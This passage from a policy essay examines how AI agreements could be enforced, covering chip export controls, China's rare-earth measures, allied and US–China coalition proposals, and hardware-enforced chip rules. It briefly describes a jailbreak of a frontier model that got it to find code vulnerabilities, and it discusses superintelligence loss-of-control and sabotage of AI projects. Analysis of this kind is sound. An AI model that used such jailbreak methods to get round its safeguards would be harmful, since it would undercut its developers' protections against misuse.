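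The controls seem stronger against countries like Malaysia, which have no large chip designer and import nearly all their advanced AI chips. Data centres there usually let American inspectors in to avoid the blacklist, and local governments cooperate to keep American business. Huawei wants to sell to these countries, but it has few chips to spare while it cannot meet demand in China.

### China's rare earths

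Chinese companies dominate the mining and refining of several metals needed for electronics and weapons, and China's government has used this dominance to respond to chip controls. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, which manufacturers use in strong magnets.

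On 9 October 2025, China announced controls that copied the reach of the American rules. They covered five more rare earths and required a Chinese licence for certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, or if the manufacturer had used Chinese rare-earth technology. Selling a German-made magnet to the United States could therefore require Beijing's permission. China would have reviewed licence applications involving the most advanced chips case by case. Ten days earlier, the United States had extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by companies already on it, which affected thousands of Chinese firms.

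Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, but on 30 October he and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the October controls for a year. The United States suspended the blacklist extension for a year and halved a 20 percent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) credits China's controls with helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

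China's threat is strongest for gallium, judging by the production shares in the same article. China produces 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony. If American buyers depended on China to the same extent, a complete cut-off would multiply their costs by 10 for gallium, 2.2 for graphite and 1.25 for antimony, assuming an elasticity of 3. Gallium makes up only a tiny part of the cost of most products, so manufacturers could afford even a tenfold price. The greater danger is that they could not buy any and would have to stop production.

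The truce has held so far, but China is extending it for shorter periods. On 9 November 2026 China extended the pause on the October controls by two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. China's Commerce Ministry complained that the American rule on remote access violated the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures, but it kept the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony suspended until 27 January 2027. Licensing requirements and a ban on sales to American military users remain in force, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

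*Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026) reports that fear of losing rare earths had been one reason for the Trump administration's lenient chip policy. The November rule shows that this fear did not prevent new controls. But the United States now has to weigh the risk of losing rare earths, a kind of risk it could ignore when it threatened South Korea in 1975, and China can increase that risk every time a suspension comes up for renewal.

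### Whether one hegemon remains

The United States has almost hegemonic power over countries that import AI chips. It can add a licence requirement without asking the Netherlands, Taiwan or Japan. When it did so in November, South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. But the factories and the most important machines are in other countries, and the controls would not last without those countries' cooperation. A Dutch or Taiwanese government that resisted could seriously harm American companies, which have no other source for many of these goods.

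The United States and China can each cut the other off economically. Clayton and colleagues estimate that American power rests on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing. Both governments have retreated from threats when the other responded. If either tried to enforce an AI limit on the other, the result would probably resemble the Busan truce, in which each side eased its own penalties in exchange for relief from the other's.

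Using a chokepoint gives the target a reason to find substitutes, and the formula suggests that the first substitutes weaken the chokepoint most. If China raised its share of the AI chips it makes for itself from a tenth to a fifth, losing the rest would multiply its costs by 2.2 instead of 3.2. The same applies to American efforts to mine and refine metals outside China. Reducing dependence on Chinese gallium from 99 to 80 percent would cut the multiplier from 10 to 2.2. Clayton and colleagues reach a similar result in their larger model, where countries can gain much of their security by diversifying a few key inputs.

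Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and other business figures close to Trump argue that the United States should keep selling AI chips to China. Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia's chips have less reason to help Huawei improve its own, and the United States can threaten to cut off supply only while it is still selling. The argument has merit, but China's government has refused to let its companies become as dependent on American chips as the argument requires. Selling also gives China the computing power that an agreement limiting AI would restrict. Members of Congress who favour tighter controls would rather use the leverage now, while the American lead is large enough for it to matter.

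So far the chokepoint has weakened slowly. Four years after the first controls, Chinese companies were still renting or smuggling nearly half their computing power, which they probably would not have done if Chinese chips were as good. The controls probably sped up China's search for substitutes, but its government had been subsidising a domestic chip industry since well before 2022 and would have continued without them.

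The United States may lose other countries' trust before it loses its technological lead. Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant power can gain by committing to limit its coercion, because other countries then have less reason to avoid its network. American policy has offered no such commitment. Between January 2025 and November 2026 the United States announced a worldwide licensing system, abandoned it, sold China exemptions, and then told data centres in Southeast Asia that business it had tolerated had been illegal since 2023. A guarantee of chips for every country that kept to an AI agreement would give importers a reason to stay dependent on American suppliers. The guarantee would be worth little unless it bound future presidents, and the November rule lets the Commerce Secretary add a country to the list after consulting one other official.

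## A US-led bloc that trades AI access for compliance, and the June 2026 cut-off

Several proposals would have the United States and its allies supply AI chips and services to states that accept the bloc's rules and withhold them from states that refuse. Supporters think this is the most realistic way to enforce an AI agreement, because the United States and its allies already control the main chokepoints and coordinate some of their export controls. For this to work, other states must believe they will keep their access as long as they comply. The US government gave them reason to doubt this in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models.

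### Amodei's entente of democracies

The best-known version is the "entente strategy" in Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a coalition of democracies to secure the AI supply chain, build powerful systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share in AI's benefits (the "carrot") to countries that support its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same terms than continuing to compete.

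Amodei argues that democracies should lead in AI because it could greatly improve propaganda and surveillance, and he sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy by itself. In June 2026 his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. If he is right about the size of the advantage, denying a state chips would be a far heavier penalty than any tariff.

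The 2026 essay also gives the coalition's members more duties. They would share chips freely among themselves, coordinate their safety rules, help defend each other, and reject AI-powered repression. Countries with less democratic governments could join if they met these standards. Amodei does not say who would decide whether a country had met them.

The 2024 entente would reward countries for supporting the coalition's political aims, while its leading members developed AI as fast as they could. It was not designed to enforce a limit on AI, so a state could strictly restrict its own AI developers and still be denied chips. The 2026 version comes closer to enforcement because members would have to follow common safety policies.

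Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is fundamentally flawed and against American security interests. He thinks nobody yet knows how to control AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, so the winner of the race could lose control of what it had built. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the strategy, since denying chips to China holds back the Chinese competitors of his company, Anthropic. Anthropic made a case similar to his in *2028* (May 2026), which calls computing power the most important ingredient for developing AI.

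### Slowing down with China

Amodei's position had changed by September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Under his plan, as described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent access to their work, and companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

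In 2024 Amodei expected adversaries to give up competing and join the bloc. The newer plan allows for an agreement between rivals that are still competing. Falcucci writes in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to a Singapore newspaper, that the essay refers to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. That precedent is modest, since the first agreement from those talks, in 1972, was a shallow freeze on missile launchers.

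Amodei still wants tighter controls on chips for China and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. He seems to think the American lead makes a slowdown safe, because the democracies could lose some time and still be ahead. But China would have to accept a slowdown that preserved its disadvantage. The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. President Trump also dismissed calls to slow down that weekend, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

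### Chips for Peace

Three months before Amodei's first essay, O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, had proposed a bloc with a clearer set of rules. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who formerly worked at OpenAI, takes the name from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which led to the founding of the IAEA. Members would make three commitments:

- regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes
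- share the benefits of safe systems, especially with poorer members
- keep non-members from developing or obtaining high-risk systems

Each commitment is meant to support the others. Sharing benefits compensates states for the cost of regulating, and export controls prevent outsiders from undercutting states that regulate. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the supply chain for advanced chips. The bloc could expel a state that failed to comply, and that state would lose access to frontier AI hardware and software.

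A central organisation would set the standards, and members would write them into their own laws. Its experts could inspect members, and members could evaluate each other, as FATF members do. O'Keefe expects the most influential members, such as the United States, to find and correct other lapses through intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy. Because the United States would have a leading role in detecting lapses and be the state best able to punish them, he also wants procedures to check powerful members that act alone.

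He suggests the bloc could begin as a new CoCom. CoCom's veto would not provide that check, because it let members block sales but gave customers no right to buy. To restrain the United States, the bloc would need a rule preventing any one member from cutting off a state that the others considered compliant.

The benefits could include subsidised use of AI models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe would let recipient countries take the lead in choosing them, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. He also warns that a state might collect its share of chips and models and then leave. The nuclear programme that inspired the proposal had this problem when India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water.

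O'Keefe's plan depends on governments regulating their own companies in good faith. He acknowledges that they may be lenient towards companies that serve their security aims, and that regulating their own AI projects would be harder still. He leaves open whether to admit China. He thinks China's absence would seriously weaken the bloc if China built an independent chip industry.

### A joint allied project

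Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would withhold chips from countries that fail inspections. He also proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier AI together, with a partnership of governments and companies carrying out the largest training runs at a few heavily protected sites. He expects the data centre for a leading model in 2030 to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than most allies could afford alone.

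The partnership would start with a pilot project, expand if that succeeded, and gradually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Belfield argues that such a partnership could be more legitimate and secure than a project run by one technology company or one state. He notes that no AI company in 2024 met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A developer at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

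Joint development would make some enforcement easier. If all permitted frontier training took place at known sites, inspectors could treat a very large run anywhere else as a violation, whatever its purpose. The concentrated chip supply chain also gives the partners unusual control. Belfield points out that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of goods with both civilian and military uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many stages of AI chip production have only one to three.

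Whether the United States could cut off its allies would depend on where the partnership kept its data centres and models. If everything were on American soil, an ally could pay for the project and still lose access if the United States ordered it. Sites in several countries, each with its own copy of the model, would prevent this, but each extra copy would be one more that thieves could target or a departing member could take.

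### Why the promise counts as much as the threat

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only if the target believes it will be spared when it gives in. A simple calculation shows how much this matters for an AI bloc. Let B be what access to the bloc's AI is worth to a country beyond its best alternative, and c what the rules cost it. Let q be the chance that the bloc cuts the country off although it complies, and r the chance that it keeps its access although it violates the rules. Complying pays if

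(1 − q)B − c > rB, which is the same as q + r < 1 − c/B

In the earlier example, American chips were worth 30 units more than the best alternative and following the rule meant giving up 20, so the two risks together must stay below one third.

| Chance of being cut off while complying | Chance of keeping access while violating | Net gain from complying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 0% | 4 |
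| 0% | 20% | 4 |
| 20% | 20% | −2 |
| 40% | 0% | −2 |

An unreliable promise of access weakens the bargain exactly as much as an unreliable threat to cut it off. Catching every violator reduces r to zero, but the country should still refuse if it sees a 40 percent chance of losing access despite complying. Iran's experience after 2018 raised that probability, q, for every government that watched it.

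A sudden cut-off can also leave a country worse off than if it had never joined, because its hospitals and banks may have come to rely on the bloc's models. If the disruption causes a loss of another 30 units, a 20 percent risk of a cut-off is enough to make complying a losing choice, even when every violator is caught.

The bloc can choose how to provide access, but each method has a drawback. It can switch off a model that runs on its own servers within hours, which lets it punish violations quickly but means recipients can't count on keeping access. Chips delivered to a country stay there, though the bloc can refuse to replace them. A copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, is the most reliable benefit because nobody can take it back, but this also means a country can break the rules and keep the weights. O'Keefe wants benefits that empower recipients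 without letting them gain by defecting, which favours services the bloc can withdraw.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most powerful model. Claude Fable 5 was available to anyone and had safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only trusted partners received it. Chow (2026) reports in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that the company had warned that Fable 5 could cause serious damage without its safeguards.

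The next day, someone claimed on X to have defeated them, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to a legal analysis published by Mondaq.

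Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night, including Americans. The order did not require this, but many customers share the same online service, and Anthropic had no practical way to separate them by nationality at short notice. Its older models remained available, and it restored access to the new ones some weeks later.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) is the main public account of the reason for the suspension. According to the company, the letter cited "national security authorities" but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

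The statement names no statute. The Commerce Department normally controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts its decisions from most of the public notice and court review that apply to other federal rules. The department can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, as it did with Nvidia in August 2022. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which is why the order could cover Anthropic's foreign staff.

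Reports described the June order as the first American export control on specific AI models. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The June order went further in one respect, because it stopped foreigners from using the models over the internet even though the weights never left Anthropic's control.

### The security argument and Anthropic's objection

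The government's concern was serious because models of this class can find software weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Days earlier, Amodei had written that their predecessor, Mythos Preview, showed AI models to be tools "of global and national strategic consequence". If a jailbreak gave any user those abilities, a month's notice would have given attackers a month to use them. Unlike a brief suspension, a successful attack on a bank or power grid cannot be reversed. Officials may also have had intelligence that they could not put in a letter.

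Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It said the method was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards before the release, and had found no method that worked broadly. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, nearly all new frontier models would be halted.

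It is hard to judge between them because the government did not publish its evidence. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic had filed a draft for a stock market listing that month. That gave the company a strong interest in playing down the danger. Anthropic conceded that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, and that someone would likely find a broad jailbreak eventually. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (2026) reports that an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration had only just begun to ease. The dispute is a reason to be suspicious of the government's motive, but it does not show what that motive was.

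Using nationality as the dividing line is harder to defend. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal, while a British engineer protecting a hospital's computers lost a useful tool. The department may have chosen nationality because its export powers apply to foreigners and not to Americans at home.

Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe models under a statute, through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. In his June essay, Amodei had proposed limiting the power to four kinds of risk, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. These safeguards would protect American developers but would not give any say to foreign governments that relied on the models.

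### How allies could read the cut-off

Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the June order gave close allies no better terms than anyone else. It treated a British official like any other foreigner, even though the UK's institute had helped test Fable. Britain and the EU could protest, but they had no formal way to contest the decision because no agreement entitled them to the models. The order also gave Anthropic's foreign customers no warning, whereas the November rule on remote access had given data centres a grace period.

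Any estimate of how much allies will spend to avoid another cut-off has to account for what they had already planned to spend. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large data centres. In June 2025 Britain promised up to £500 million for a unit to develop its domestic AI industry. Both already wanted to depend less on foreign suppliers, so a larger budget after June 2026 would not by itself show that the cut-off caused the increase.

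The cut-off probably did little practical damage. Fable had been public for three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and customers could return to Anthropic's older models or use a competitor's. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how much an ally would concede to keep access. An order covering every American developer would leave foreign customers with much weaker substitutes and give the United States far more leverage.

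The order showed that one department of one government could withdraw a frontier model from the rest of the world within hours, without another country's consent. A government could use the same means to enforce an AI agreement, but this order was not an attempt to enforce an international rule. No agreement on AI existed, the government accused no state of a violation, and foreign governments could not regain access by changing their conduct.

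A bloc could use the same means against a violator, though it would need to target it more precisely. Penalising one country's citizens wherever they live would require AI companies to check their users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need such controls. Blocking a country by location is easier, and AI companies already do it, but users can disguise where they are.

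An agreement could also, for example, let any member suspend a model immediately for two weeks, but require the other members to see the evidence and approve any longer suspension. Members could then respond quickly to a dangerous jailbreak, and a compliant state would be less likely to lose access for long. The United States would have to write the limit into its own law, because otherwise the Commerce Department could send another letter when the two weeks ran out.

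## The proposed coalition led by the United States and China

A bloc of the United States and its allies would leave out China, the only other country close to the frontier of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, proposes instead that both powers accept the same limits and impose them together on everyone else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) is a draft of such a treaty, written for MIRI. The United States and China could probably get most other states to comply, because a country refused chips by one could no longer get them from the other, but nobody could put the same pressure on the two powers themselves.

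Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement they propose does not exist. The United States and China have since agreed to discuss the risks of AI, but as of December 2026 they had not agreed to limit its development.

### Training limits and the Executive Council

The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations need permission. Members must move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities that inspectors can visit. The draft also bans research into better general training methods, because a run of the permitted size would otherwise produce a more capable system each year.

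An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, which could later admit others. The Council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto any decision of the Coalition Technical Body, the organisation that would track chips and update the rules. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could tighten a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The Council could invite other states to its debates, but they would have no vote.

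Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the comparison is misleading because that Board has 35 members and no vetoes. The Council would work more like a UN Security Council with only two members.

Requiring both powers to agree makes some rules very strict. A run that needs permission cannot start in any member country until an American and a Chinese inspector at the site have both approved it in writing. Either power could therefore legally stop a medium-sized run in the other's territory. The same requirement weakens the penalties, because the Council cannot penalize the United States or China without that country's consent.

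### From export controls to force

The first penalty for states that do not join is that members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. Members would also need the technical body's permission to sell non-members any other chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, which includes the processors in modern phones and computers. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also stop renting AI computing power to non-members if necessary. Members could normally buy AI chips from each other.

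MIRI's *Summary* describes how the coalition could respond to a suspected violation. The last column of the table below follows from the Council's consensus rule and would change if negotiators barred an accused member from voting.

| Response | Who decides | Could the United States or China block it if accused? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand an explanation within five days | Any member | No |
| Inspect a suspected site at short notice | Executive Council | Yes |
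| Order more monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions | Executive Council | Yes |
| Restrict trade, freeze assets or ban visas | Each member for itself | No |
| Attack the project by cyber or military means | Each member for itself, with a later review by the Council | No |

Under Article XII, members may take "protective actions" themselves if they have credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence. A member may use force only in an emergency or after other means have failed, and it must explain its reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the project stops. The Council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate, but a Council member that carried out the attack could veto a finding against itself.

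MIRI cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for lawful military action. But under Chapter VII the Security Council authorises the force, while Article XII would let a single government decide. Members could agree to accept such attacks on one another, but they could not waive the rights of a country that refused to join. The Charter would still protect that country from attack unless the Security Council had authorised it or the attacker was acting in self-defence.

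### Why the authors chose two powers

Scher and colleagues argue that no limit can work unless both the United States and China accept it. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause that left out other countries would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer reached the same point. The United States and China would therefore have to restrain everyone else as well as themselves, and Scher and colleagues think the two countries' combined influence could bring in nearly all other states.

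The coalition is also meant to make decisions quickly. AI methods can change within months, and two governments can revise a threshold faster than a hundred can. Each power would keep checking the other with its own satellites and spies, so neither would have to trust international inspectors.

The argument shows that both powers are necessary, but not that they need to be the only ones with a vote. The Netherlands and Taiwan, for example, control essential stages of chip production. The draft allows the Council to admit such states, but either founding member could block them. Admitting Taiwan would be especially difficult because China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it does for its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. They don't explain how it could accept an agreement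 whose Council includes China but not Taiwan.

### Soviet–American collusion on nuclear weapons

In a 2015 article, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute the spread of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union. Both superpowers benefited from keeping nuclear weapons scarce. Each could restrain its own allies more easily than its rival's, so both gained if each restrained its own. A more common account treats the NPT as a bargain in which other states gave up nuclear weapons in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament.

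The treaty's negotiation supports Coe and Vaynman's argument. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the disarmament talks in Geneva and submitted identical drafts in August 1967. By then, the United States had dropped a plan for NATO allies to share control of a nuclear fleet, which the Soviet Union feared would give West Germany access to the bomb. The Soviet Union in turn did not contest the American nuclear weapons already stationed in Europe.

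The United States and the Soviet Union then put pressure on their own partners. The United States stopped South Korea from buying a reprocessing plant, and in 1985 the Soviet Union made North Korea join the NPT before it would supply nuclear power reactors. They also acted together against a third country. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that its satellites had found preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. The United States confirmed this, Western governments pressed South Africa, and the test did not take place. South Africa still went on to build six bombs, which it dismantled around 1990.

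The NPT let the superpowers keep their nuclear weapons and did not require them to accept IAEA inspections, as nearly everyone else had to. Any nuclear-weapon state in the treaty can veto an amendment. The superpowers also promised to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race, but the Soviet arsenal grew from fewer than 10,000 warheads in 1968 to about 40,000 in 1986, and neither superpower faced a penalty.

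The NPT case is good evidence that two rivals can cooperate to restrain others while competing with each other, but much weaker evidence that they would restrain themselves. MIRI's draft would hold the United States and China to the same training limits as everyone else, whereas the NPT let the superpowers keep building the weapons it denied to others. The Soviet–American arms treaties are closer precedents for that part of the plan, but the early ones required little change from either side.

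### How quickly a power could break out

An agreement enforced by two powers depends on how much time each has to respond if the other breaks it. MIRI's draft allows existing data centres to keep running, so a power that expelled the inspectors would already have the chips it needed. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the banned level. A large data centre would take proportionally less time, assuming its chips work together as efficiently as a small cluster's.

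| Operations in the run | With 16 H100s | With 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> (needs permission above this) | 7 days | 2 minutes |
| 10<sup>24</sup> (banned above this) | 2 years | 3 hours |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 200 years | 12 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 2,000 years | 4 months |

The accused power could exceed the limit 40 times over before its five days to explain itself ended. A run of that size would not necessarily produce anything dangerous, since developers had already trained models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations before the draft appeared. But the other power would have only weeks or months to act, whereas the United States expected South Korea to need most of a decade to build a nuclear bomb. Scher and colleagues considered having countries dismantle the chips and the factories that make them, which might lengthen the warning to ten years or more. They rejected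 this because countries would also lose the safe uses of AI.

Each government's temptation to break the agreement would depend on what it believes about superintelligence. If both agreed with MIRI that anyone who built it with present methods would probably cause human extinction, neither would expect to gain by cheating. But a government that thought it could control superintelligence would see a chance of lasting military superiority. The two powers would then need some way to enforce the agreement against each other.

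### Ending the agreement in response

The simplest penalty for cheating is for the other power to stop complying too, which either side can do alone, without a court or vote. Suppose the pause is worth 10 units a year to each power, and each values a year at 95 percent of the one before. All the years of the pause together are then worth 200 units. If each month of head start is worth 20 units once the race resumes, a power gains by cheating if it expects to hide it for more than ten months. Better inspections reduce the temptation by shortening the head start.

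The threat to resume the race works only if the violator's rival can still catch up. It would fail if the head start allowed the violator to build a system that could stop its rival from competing. Resuming the race would also bring back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent, so a violator might doubt that its rival would do so over a small breach.

In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Russia denied it and deployed the missile. The treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after years of diplomacy. Within weeks, the United States tested a similar missile of its own. Withdrawing allowed it to match the violation but did not reverse it. The five-year delay did not decide the nuclear balance, but a similar delay over AI could give the violator an insurmountable lead.

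MIRI's draft includes rules meant to make leaving the coalition harder. A departing member must give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the NPT, and must help the coalition ensure that the member doesn't keep the capacity to develop superintelligence. A similar requirement in the NPT could have stopped North Korea from leaving with its plutonium. But it would hardly restrain the United States or China, because either could refuse to hand over its chips, and the Council would normally need that country's consent before acting.

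### Sabotaging the rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) describes a form of deterrence that needs no agreement. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it, which would give those rivals reason to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin covertly, for example by getting insiders to corrupt a training run, then attack data centres and power plants with cyberweapons, and finally bomb them. If every state expected this, none would make a bid for dominance. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

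Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the nuclear comparison in 2025. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after a nuclear attack, an event that is hard to mistake, whereas MAIM requires a government to strike first, based on an estimate of what a rival's computers are about to achieve. The government might strike too late, fail to destroy a dispersed project, or start a war with a nuclear power over a project that was not dangerous.

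The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold emphasised that although satellites can find a data centre, an advance in training methods may leave no visible sign. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that spies can learn what satellites miss, and that deterrence does not require perfect knowledge. Their reply is reasonable for a large company whose staff a foreign government can recruit or hack, but weaker for a small secret team.

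David Abecassis of MIRI objected that MAIM's red line came too late and was too unclear. Hendrycks and his co-authors were most concerned about AI systems that rapidly improve their successors, a process that could be well under way before a rival noticed. Abecassis wanted earlier limits that both sides could observe. The draft agreement he later co-wrote sets such limits on chips and operations, which inspectors can count.

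Scher and colleagues note that the agreement would also make sabotage easier by concentrating chips in known facilities, and they expect this to strengthen deterrence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 worked in a similar way, since each superpower limited its defences against the other's missiles and so remained vulnerable to them. But a power that planned to break out of the agreement could use the list of chip facilities to destroy its rival's data centres first.

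Iran's nuclear programme is the best test of sabotage so far. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. The 2025 bombing did far more damage but also ended most inspections. Unlike those attacks, an American strike on a Chinese data centre would risk nuclear retaliation, so a threat to carry one out would be less believable unless the United States considered the project there almost as dangerous as war.

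### Chips that enforce the rules

If the chips themselves blocked forbidden runs, neither power would need to punish the other. Each chip would contain a protected component that checks the chip's activity against a set of rules. For example, the component might prevent the chip from exchanging data quickly with more than 15 others unless the chip had a licence for a larger cluster. The chip would ignore any rules that lacked a valid digital signature, a code that the chip can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

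James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed a detailed version, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in 2025. A "guarantee processor" would monitor each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant casing. The designs would be public so that American and Chinese engineers could look for hidden weaknesses. Governments could use the processors just to prove to each other what their chips had done, or also to enforce agreed rules automatically. MIRI's draft includes a simpler possibility, devices that let the Executive Council switch off chips whose use it cannot verify.

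The rules would need regular updates as training methods improved, so whoever held the keys for signing those updates would control what every chip in the world could do. If the United States held the only key, it could switch off Chinese data centres in a trade dispute, so China would refuse to install the chips. Chinese officials already distrust American hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, and the company denied that its chips contained a kill switch.

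The designers could require several states' keys for each update.

| Keys needed for an update | Fewest states that can change a rule | Fewest that can block a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring more keys for an update makes it harder for a few states to misuse the system, but easier to block a change. If an update needed three of five keys, the United States and two allies could switch off every chip in China. China would probably demand that no update take effect without its own key, and the United States would ask for the same. Each would then have a veto over updates to the chips, as it would in the Executive Council.

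The effect of a deadlock depends on whether the old rules expire. If they stay in force, they gradually become too weak. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cluster limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below a single chip within three years to provide the same protection. The ban on research is meant to slow these improvements, but it could fail. If licences instead expire unless all the key holders renew them, a deadlock would shut down the chips, including those serving hospitals and banks. As the expiry date approached, a government could demand unrelated concessions in return for renewing, as China can with its rare-earth controls.

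Today's chips do not have secure enough controls. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls that could resist a capable state trying to cheat secretly. A state that had decided to break the agreement openly could take the chips apart or make chips without the controls in its own factories. Inspectors would still have to check the hardware and the factories.

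Rule-enforcing chips would therefore work best against companies and against countries that import their chips. If the United States or China cheated, the chips would slow the cheating and make it easier to detect, but the other power would still have to respond by resuming the race or attacking the project. Combining intact chips with permanent inspectors and fewer large clusters would give that power more time to choose. No design proposed so far would force either country to comply if it was determined not to.

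### Two enforcers and everyone else

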